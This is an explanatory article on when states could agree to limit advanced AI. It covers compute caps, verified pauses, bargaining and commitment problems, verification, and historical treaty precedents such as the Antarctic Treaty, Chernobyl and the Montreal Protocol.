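# Windows for International Agreement on Advanced AI

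## What an international agreement on AI needs, and how timing affects it

A window for agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a period when the key states could conclude and enforce an agreement that they could not conclude or could not enforce earlier or later. The idea comes up often in the debate on whether governments should limit the most capable AI systems, because many people who want limits think the chance to get them is temporary. They disagree about when that chance comes and what ends it, and others doubt that agreement depends much on timing.

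An agreement here means a binding commitment between states under international law. Governments have often discussed AI but have not made an agreement that limits how capable AI systems may become. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step stops either country from building more capable systems.

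### What the proposals would do

Several proposals cap the compute used for training, on the reasoning that a developer who cannot use much of it cannot train a much stronger model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unregulated. The cap is tight, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. To enforce the cap, the agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute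 Governance* (2025) proposes the same kind of threshold under the name "Compute Pause Button".

Even with a cap on compute, better algorithms and training data would keep improving the models that developers train under the limit, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines the difficult task of checking what researchers are working on.

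A verified pause stops AI development at an agreed level of capability. The fullest version is Plan A, which forecasters laid out as a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, let capabilities rise under mutual inspection, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the project, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that auditors from both sides can enter.

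Shared control goes further and puts advanced systems in common hands. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies that would give its members access to advanced AI. Among its precedents they listed the Atomic Development Authority, the central body in the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They tentatively suggested that developing AI together or sharing access to it could give states a reason to accept the rules that come with it. They also noted a drawback, which is that the same general-purpose system has civilian and military uses, so a body that distributes it may also spread the danger.

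A state is a necessary party to any of these agreements if its refusal would make everyone else's restraint pointless or the checks unworkable. The United States and China come first on every list, followed by the places that make the chips, above all Taiwan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without binding anyone else, they estimate that the next country would take their place, probably within a couple of years. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, describe a deal that begins with the United States and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Finke assumes an agreement between NATO members and China, with some weaker states staying outside.

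### Three conditions

An agreement needs terms that every necessary party prefers to having no agreement. The set of such terms is the bargaining range. In an invented example, two states want advanced AI, which is worth 100 units in total. The leader has the most capable AI programme and the follower has the second most capable. If they race, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of taking everything and the follower has a 30 per cent chance. Racing is therefore worth 56 units to the leader and 24 to the follower. Both are better off with any deal that prevents the catastrophe and gives the leader more than 56 units and the follower more than 24. That leaves 20 units to bargain over, minus the cost of inspections.

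If both governments think there is no danger, racing is worth 70 to one and 30 to the other. An agreement then has no gain to share, and any spending on inspections makes it a loss, so the range of deals both would accept is empty. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that many American policymakers and think tanks describe the real competition in similar terms, as zero-sum, on the theory that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) wins. Overconfidence can also empty the range, even when both sides accept the 20 per cent danger. A leader that puts its chance of winning the race at 80 per cent will hold out for 64, and a follower that puts its own at 50 per cent will hold out for 40, which adds up to 104 when there is only 100 to divide.

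It is hard to say whether a range exists between the United States and China today. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, AsiaOne reported. These statements suggest that the two sides value a deal very differently, but they don't show that the range is empty, because speeches are poor evidence of what a government would accept in private.

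Two sides can fail to agree even when there is a range of terms they both prefer to racing, because most of a deal consists of promises about the future. A commitment problem is a failure to agree because a party cannot credibly promise to keep the terms once its position has changed. In the 100-unit example, the two sides might settle on 65 for the leader and 35 for the follower. The follower would shut its largest projects, while the leader, having promised only to slow down, would keep its engineers and chips. A year later, the leader's chance of winning a renewed race would have risen from 70 to 95 per cent. Racing would then be worth 76 units to it, more than the 65 it agreed to. The follower foresees this and refuses to sign, even though both sides would have done better under a deal that lasted.

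Nobody in that story is misinformed or irrational. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a similar result by the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who found that rivals who know everything about each other may still fight because an advantage won today also brings benefits later. There is also no authority above the great powers to enforce their promises. The London think tank Chatham House observes that most international institutions lack the means to constrain the states and companies that lead in AI. One technical remedy would let each signatory hold a key to the others' data centres and halt their work by withholding it. Finke expects that without such a mechanism, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

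The remaining condition is verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact does not require trust, only that each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Each side fears a breakout, in which the other resumes forbidden work, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage. A party therefore needs a response window, which is enough time to detect a breakout and respond before it succeeds.

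Verification can fail even when two governments both want a pause and intend to keep it. Suppose each runs military data centres. An inspection thorough enough to show that a centre is not training a forbidden model would also reveal what the armed forces use it for, so neither government lets inspectors in and the talks collapse. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan summarises, think this trade-off explains why arms control is so rare.

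AI development is easier to inspect because it relies on large facilities and traceable chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both estimates come from people who favour the deal. Inspection would also become much harder if dangerous training no longer needed enormous facilities, because anyone could hide a machine of the size a university might own.

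The conditions for an agreement depend on each other. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, each must pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from a breakout, and the pause can hold as long as that cost does not exceed what the pause is worth to either country. Poor verification therefore narrows the bargaining range, and in the worked example, doubling the monitoring cost rules out the agreement from the start. This dependence is general, but the doubling result is little guide to real budgets because its inputs come from an illustrative scenario in which an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time, a figure Gan treats as the top of a range.

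### When the conditions meet

A window is a period in which all three conditions hold at once. A frightening accident might persuade both governments that the danger is real, which would widen the bargaining range, but there would still be no window if they had no way to inspect each other.

A missed window is only one possible explanation when a period passes without an agreement. The conditions for an agreement may never have been in place. If the leader's minimum demand was always more than the follower would give, diplomacy could not have changed the result. The conditions may also have been in place without any government acting on them. This can happen in Gan's model because racing remains a stable outcome even where cooperation would also be one, and a government that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Or governments may have acted but run out of time, for example because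 the conditions lasted eight months and the treaty needed two years.

The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is true. If the conditions never came together, the useful work is on cheaper inspection or better terms. If time is short, it helps to have a text and trained inspectors ready, which is why Scher and colleagues say they drafted an agreement that they admit lacks political support. To counter plain inaction, MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes deciding in advance when governments would act. Governments would define a threshold of AI capability, and a panel of experts would confirm when a system had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and convene an international convention. A month is very little time to negotiate, so most of the bargaining would need to happen before the threshold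 is crossed.

Advocates of windows point to three occasions on which the conditions might come together:

- Before anyone knows who will lead, each state might accept even-handed terms as insurance against coming second, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on that shared uncertainty.
- After a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid, governments might accept costs that they had refused, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that fast progress may be politically feasible only in such a crisis.
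- While one country is far ahead, it might be able to afford restraint, as in a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) in which the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and, facing a Chinese threat of war, lets China verify that it is going slowly.

One of these claims depends on nobody being ahead and another on somebody being far ahead, so both conditions can't hold in the same year. Miotti (2026) believes in the power of a shock but, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

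Advocates also name two processes that close the window for an agreement. Diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI to more states, firms and people, which increases both the number of parties an agreement must include and the number of places where AI work can be hidden. Entrenchment occurs when an advantage or arrangement becomes so established that those who hold it will not give it up and others cannot make them.

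### The sceptical view

The sceptical view is that agreement depends on states' interests rather than on timing. States sign when the terms serve them and comply for as long as that remains true. On this view, two governments that want a deal but miss it this year will get it next year, and favourable moments make no difference if they don't want one. Much of the research on cooperation between rivals is at least compatible with this, including two explanations that don't involve a deadline. Axelrod and Keohane, in Gan's summary, hold that cooperation is easier when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and Barrett holds that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each party.

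Sceptics and advocates of the window view disagree less than it seems, because interests change. If a warning shot raises a government's estimate of the danger from zero to 20 per cent, a sceptic can credit any resulting agreement to the change in interests, and an advocate can credit it to the moment. They disagree about whether the opportunity lasts and whether it returns. On the window view, two states could reach terms at one time and be unable to reach them later, however much they had come to want an agreement. Gan's model shows that this is at least coherent. What each country values stays fixed throughout the worked example, yet cooperation is possible only until month 18.9 of the pause, because growing compute shortens the time a country has to respond to a breakout. This result is theoretical, and whether anything similar has happened between real governments is a historical question.

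Private records of what each government would have accepted are the best evidence of whether a window was open. If the two sides' minimum terms never overlapped during a supposed window, it was never open. A similar agreement ten years later counts against the claim that the chance had gone for good. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls that the United States pursued arms limits and test bans with the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, long after it had lost its nuclear monopoly. Sceptics can take this as proof that chances return, but it can also be used to argue that warning shots create chances by frightening governments.

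Hindsight is the other difficulty. People tend to call a period a window after it has produced a treaty, and they forget the scares and long leads that produced none. A fair test has to select periods by a rule set in advance and include those that led to no treaty.

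## Agreement before anyone knows who will lead

The case for an early agreement is that a state has much more reason to accept terms that protect the loser of the race to advanced AI when it might still lose than when it knows it is winning. If that is right, the best time to settle who gets what from AI is before a clear leader emerges.

### Where the argument comes from

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the general version of this argument in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book on how everyone in a society could agree to its constitution. Unanimity looks hopeless when people vote on particular measures, because each voter knows what they stand to gain or lose. As Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* (2023) explains, there is more room for agreement when people choose a rule, because nobody can be certain how it will affect their own position. A dairy farmer would fight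 a cut in the support price of milk, but might back a general rule against political interference in any price, since it is much harder to work out whether that rule would leave him richer or poorer. It gets harder still as a rule covers more cases and lasts longer.

Brennan and Buchanan called this condition the veil of uncertainty. People behind it know who they are but can't foresee how an arrangement will treat them. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Rawls's version is of little use to diplomats, who know which country they represent.

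The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea into the study of international regimes, which are the principles, rules and procedures that states agree on for a particular issue. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states manage to create regimes for some cross-border problems and fail with others that look similar. He proposed a model called institutional bargaining, in which the parties look for terms they can all accept. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he attributed the veil of uncertainty to anything that makes it hard for a party to predict how an arrangement will affect its interests over time.

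The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary, he thought that rivals should start collaborating early, while they don't know who would benefit more. Bostrom admitted that an early start is hard because few people yet see the project as important. He therefore suggested beginning with a statement of principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged a similarly early approach to the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb in 1944, before anyone had built one.

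Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn later argued that sharing might be both fair and cheap, according to a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. Everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe, so everyone should get part of the reward. Many aims also need only a limited amount of money, and 0.00001 per cent of future output might give every person an income of $40,000. For that, the world economy would have to be nearly 30 million times its present size.

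### Splitting a prize

Suppose two states are racing for a prize of 100 units. The winner takes everything unless they agree to share, and for now there is no danger of catastrophe. Each state values x units at the square root of x, so the whole prize is worth 10 and a quarter of it is worth 5. If each is equally likely to win, racing is worth half of 10, or 5, to each state. An equal split gives each 50 units for certain, worth 7.07, so both prefer the split.

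If one side pulls ahead and its chance of winning passes about 71 per cent, racing is worth more to it than the 7.07 it would get from an equal split, so it refuses that split. It would still accept a large enough share. At a 90 per cent chance, racing is worth 9 to the leader, so it would accept 81 units or more, and the follower would accept anything above 1 unit.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Units left to bargain over |
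|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

A clear leader therefore changes the terms of an agreement but does not necessarily eliminate the bargaining range. The range shrinks, however, and at 99 per cent an inspection system that cost 2 units would use up all of it.

Sharing produces a gain in this example only because each state values units by their square root. If each valued 100 units at twice 50, a leader with a 90 per cent chance would demand 90, the follower would demand 10, and neither would gain from sharing. The square root is a reasonable way to model wealth, since a country's second trillion dollars matters less than its first, but it suits military supremacy less well, because half of a decisive advantage may be worth nothing.

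A leader that fears catastrophe may accept nearly the same terms as an uncertain one. With the 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from the earlier example, racing is worth only 7.2 to a leader that would otherwise win 90 per cent of the time. It would then settle for about 52 units, which is almost an equal split.

Sharing also runs into the commitment problem, because the winner has to share only after it has won, when it gets nothing in return. Not knowing who will win makes countries more willing to sign, but it does nothing to make the winner keep its promise. Forethought sees a good case for letting major powers agree in advance to share resources, partly because the result would be a more pluralistic world, but is not sure such deals will be possible. Mutual restraint is easier to commit to because both sides deliver at the same time.

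### What uncertainty does to a race

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability, which depends on things such as its wealth, and chooses how much to invest in safety. Investing more in safety lowers its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

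They compared three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Complete ignorance was always at least as safe as private knowledge. A state that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being the weaker one, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would help, and it knows its rival is equally unsure.

Public knowledge of where states stand in the race can make it safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when luck plays a large part, but it can be more dangerous when a small lead decides the race and the rivals are very hostile.

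In the extreme case, the risk a leader accepts rises steeply as its lead shrinks. Suppose that the better performer always wins, that full safety reduces performance by one unit, and that losing to the rival is 90 per cent as bad as a disaster. A leader 0.9 units ahead in capability accepts no risk of disaster, a leader 0.45 units ahead accepts a 50 per cent chance, and a leader 0.09 units ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance.

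These results concern how recklessly states race, not what they would sign. They may still pose a problem for advocates of early agreement, because the time when states would most readily agree to even terms may also be when they race most carefully and least need an agreement. The atomic bomb fits this pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain of success, and the United States went on to spend heavily and carry out its first test despite one physicist's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

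People also seem to behave differently once they know who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, not with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. This is a reason to agree on rules before anyone falls behind, although individuals in an experiment are a weak guide to how governments would behave.

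*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In this model, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is attainable makes pausing rational in a wider range of conditions, because racing might win nothing. But the two states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, even if both recognise that the race will probably end in ruin.

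That seems to contradict the prize-sharing example, in which even odds were the best case for a deal. The example assumed that both states would keep the deal, whereas Roussel and colleagues let each state decide whether to keep it. Even odds make fair terms attractive, but they also tempt states to break them, because a short sprint can settle a race between equals and near-equal rivals have less time to answer cheating.

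The effect of a visible lead depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous.

Economists who study climate treaties have asked whether countries should negotiate before or after they learn how climate change will affect each of them. In 1998, Na and Shin used a three-country model to show that negotiating beforehand can produce wider cooperation, because countries stay out once they learn they have little to gain. Later work by Finus and Pintassilgo suggests that learning harms cooperation mainly when it reveals who gains most, and much less when it reveals how large the total gain is. By the same reasoning, evidence about who is ahead in AI would make agreement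 harder, while evidence that the danger is real would make it easier. A single demonstration of a powerful new system could provide both kinds of evidence.

### Antarctica and outer space

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Nobody was mining there or knew whether mining would ever be profitable. The United States and the Soviet Union had the means to run large stations and claimed no territory, but both reserved the right to make claims later.

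The claimants formally kept their claims, but agreed not to extend them and accepted foreign stations on land they regarded as their own. The superpowers agreed not to make new claims while the treaty was in force. All twelve countries gave up military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and let the others' observers inspect any station at any time.

The Antarctic Treaty is only partly a case of the veil. Each government knew its own position well, but nobody knew what the minerals were worth, so the negotiators left mining out of the treaty. Governments returned to it in the 1980s, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining after an earlier plan to regulate it had collapsed. Uncertainty did not bring a quick settlement either. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) lists Antarctica among the cases in which states needed two decades or more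 to agree.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 looks more like an agreement made before anyone knew who would lead. Both superpowers had landed probes on the Moon in 1966, but neither had yet sent people there. Under the treaty, both gave up any claim to own the Moon or other celestial bodies, and any right to build military bases on them or put nuclear weapons in orbit. They kept what they were already using, including spy satellites and ballistic missiles that pass through space.

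Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the early space race as an example of close rivals speeding up once they could see each other's progress. The Soviet Union surprised American officials by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Ten years later, the two states agreed to limits while they were still racing to the Moon. So a close race does not prevent every agreement, although this one did not restrict the race itself.

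A sceptic can say that the parties to both treaties gave up things they did not much want, which would explain the agreements without any veil. Two other agreements help test this explanation, because they also covered unexploited resources but would have made states share the proceeds. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and neither superpower joined. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 put deep seabed mining under an international authority. The United States, whose companies were among the best placed to mine there, refused to sign, mainly because of the mining provisions.

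In all four cases, nobody knew what the resources were worth. The leading powers accepted the two agreements that mostly forbade things and rejected the two that redistributed gains. This roughly matches what Levy and colleagues expected, which was that rules requiring action would be the most contested and prohibitions would be easier to carry out. Four cases can't settle the matter, but they are discouraging for Bostrom's hope of an early commitment to share benefits. They are only mildly encouraging for a cap on AI training, because governments and companies badly want to do what a cap would forbid.

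### Objections to agreeing early

Uncertainty about who will lead doesn't help if governments believe they already know, since overconfidence on both sides can still leave no deal that both would accept. The prize-sharing example tolerates some overconfidence. If two states each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each would demand 49 of the 100 units, so a split is still possible. At 75 per cent, each would demand more than 56, and no split would satisfy both. Longer-lasting rules might help, for the reason Brennan and Buchanan gave. A government that is confident of leading next year has less reason to be confident of leading in 2040.

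Early on, governments may also think the danger is too remote to justify a treaty. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing is in a state's interest only if it thinks that losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough to outweigh the gains from winning. They argue that this fear is growing, citing a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable, but public opinion is only indirect evidence of what governments believe. Advocates of early agreement can reply that a government that expects superintelligence in 30 years loses little by promising not to build it without safeguards. But a government that makes the promise for that reason may not keep it once doing so means giving up much more.

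Rules for a technology that nobody has built are bound to be vague. Some vagueness is also needed to keep governments uncertain about who would lose, since a precise rule lets each government calculate whom it would hurt. No particular country has reason to fear a principle that AI should benefit everyone, while a cap on training at 10^24 operations would plainly restrict the countries with the most chips the most. Governments could get around this by agreeing on general terms along with a procedure for tightening them. Levy and colleagues thought that regimes which begin weak but can revise their own rules may solve problems well in the long run, and pointed to many environmental agreements. The Antarctic mining ban came 32 years after the original treaty, which may be far too slow for AI.

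Finally, uncertainty can be dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives. Governments can't see a rival's progress in AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so they assume the worst and may strike early. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving quickly could be safer than moving slowly, provided governments can follow one another's progress. Most theories of war also treat uncertainty about a rival as dangerous, though PoliSciData summarises an exception by Malone and Spaniel (2021), in which uncertainty leads risk-averse states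 to make safer offers.

Kreps assumes full artificial general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expects computers to do nearly all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. AI has since advanced at a pace closer to his forecast. He thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. He notes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

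Even if Kreps is right about ambiguity, her argument concerns what a rival can do now, while the veil concerns who will be ahead later. Two governments could open their data centres to each other without learning who will lead in ten years. But every inspection gives some clue about who is winning, so the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate completely. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, showing two hostile states that they are nearly level could make a decisive race more reckless, so limits on racing would have to take effect no later than the inspections.

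## Agreement after a warning shot

No disaster preceded the Antarctic and outer space treaties, but governments gave up little in them that they badly wanted. They would have to give up far more to limit AI, and many people who favour such limits expect governments to accept them only after a warning shot. The danger from future AI systems is abstract, and to many politicians it sounds like science fiction. An accident or attack that everyone can see might convince them that the danger is real while there is still time to act.

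### How a shock could produce a treaty

The best-known account of why governments suddenly act on some problems is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the U.S. federal government. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that would cost too much or wouldn't work. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows are short, and somebody has to be ready to use them. Policy entrepreneurs, in Kingdon's term, promote a proposal for years while they wait for a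 problem to attach it to.

A warning shot mainly affects the problem stream. In the earlier 100-unit example, two governments that saw no danger had no deal to make. A shock that convinced both of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would give them 20 units to bargain over. If it convinced only the follower, the leader would still insist on at least 70 units and the follower would accept 24, leaving 6 units that the cost of inspections could easily use up. Kingdon studied a single government, but a treaty needs the streams to come together in several governments at once, and each may see the same event quite differently.

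A warning shot can also fail to lead to an agreement before anyone starts to negotiate. AI companies are best placed to notice a dangerous incident inside their own systems, but publicity would hurt them most, so they may not disclose it. When a system fails, hospitals or banks may depend on it so heavily that they patch it and carry on. If nobody has worked out how to inspect data centres, frightened governments will turn to whatever proposal is ready, even if it addresses a different problem.

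### Six shocks since 1962

People who debate AI governance keep citing the same few precedents. The six below are well documented and had different results, so they allow some comparison. Three are nuclear accidents, which are the responsibility of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that both Cold War blocs had joined.

| Event | Harm across borders | Cause | Existing institution | Ready remedy | Result |
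|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Threatened | Clear | Direct diplomacy | A direct line between leaders | Binding agreement after 8 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible | Clear | IAEA | National safety rules | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | Suspected | UN Environment Programme | Production limits, substitutes | Treaty after 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Much of Europe | Clear | IAEA | International guidelines | Two conventions after 5 months |
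| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight | Clear | IAEA | Conventions already in force | Non-binding plan after 6 months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Worldwide | Disputed | World Health Organization | Disputed | Treaty adopted after more than 5 years |

Chernobyl is the favourite example of people who hope a warning shot will lead to agreement on AI. A reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a state to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and the other sets up a system for sending help.

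That speed owed a lot to earlier work. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff knew both reactors and treaty drafting. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had texts to work from. Complying also required little of governments. Neither convention limited the building of reactors or set safety standards for them, and governments did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a shock can quickly produce a duty to report accidents, but much weaker evidence that one can produce a cap on something states want to build.

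The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released very little radiation, although about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States reformed its regulator, and American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another. Foreign governments studied the reports and improved their own training, but the accident had exposed no gap in international law for a treaty to fill. After Chernobyl, operators around the world modeled an international association on the American institute.

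Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international nuclear accident scale, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. Most of the fallout went into the Pacific, and the 1986 conventions already covered warning and assistance. Switzerland later proposed a binding rule on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

The ozone treaty is a closer precedent for a cap on AI, because it restricted a profitable product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The industry fought regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. By then DuPont, the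 largest producer, supported limits because it expected to sell substitutes, and the Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, was pushing for a strong treaty. The first limits were modest, but members tightened them repeatedly and have since phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals.

Scientists did not firmly establish that chlorofluorocarbons caused the ozone hole until just after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so a treaty doesn't always have to wait for proof. AI is a harder case because chlorofluorocarbons gave no country a military advantage, and a company that stopped making them could sell something else, while the most capable AI system has no obvious substitute.

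Only the Cuban missile crisis involved two rivals and their strategic weapons. Eight months after coming close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Fear can clearly lead rivals to agree, although the hotline did not require either side to give up any weapons.

A high death toll does not guarantee a fast treaty. The COVID-19 pandemic caused an estimated 15 to 35 million excess deaths, but governments took until December 2021 to agree to negotiate and until May 2025 to adopt the Pandemic Agreement. The United States stayed out, the agreement has no means of enforcement, and negotiators left the rules for sharing pathogens to later talks. The dispute over the origin of the virus, which is still unresolved, damaged cooperation between the United States and China.

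Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, see a further failure in the response to the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even a small chance that a laboratory leak had killed millions should have ended the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. This research was continuing around the world with few restrictions when they wrote in August 2025. They suspect that the pandemic made the research harder to restrict by turning it into a partisan issue.

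All four shocks that led to binding agreements harmed or threatened many countries, while the two that did most of their damage in one country led to none. This pattern is suggestive, but six cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, which could combine in 16 ways even if each were only present or absent. The nuclear accidents are also not independent cases, because Three Mile Island laid some of the groundwork for the response to Chernobyl, which in turn left less to do after Fukushima. The IAEA existed during all three accidents but produced conventions after only one, so an existing institution is not enough to bring about a binding agreement.

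These cases also weren't chosen by a rule set in advance. People remember them because they were famous, and judge whether a remedy was "ready" when they already know the outcome. A different selection might look less encouraging. For example, the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia led NATO to open a cyber defence centre in Tallinn but produced no treaty.

### Eight conditions for a useful shock

In 2026, researchers sympathetic to MIRI's call for a halt proposed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet:

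- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know about AI today.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
- Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
- Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not it did.
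- Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- With a response available: a worked-out policy has well-placed advocates, and easier remedies have already failed.

Some of these conditions conflict. An event has to surprise people, but those who have never thought about the dangers of AI may not understand what it means. The condition about backlash also assumes the researchers' own conclusion, which favours restraint. They count a warning shot as a failure if governments respond by strengthening their defences, even when that is sensible.

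A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but attributing it to AI would be much harder. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, and a virus designed with AI may carry no trace of its design. An AI company might find the attacker's questions in its records if it had kept them, but it would also have to be willing to disclose them. A careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and models, or use an open model that no company monitors.

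Such a pandemic might not produce much backlash either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to argue that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. A severe outbreak could also keep governments busy for years while AI development continued at nearly full speed.

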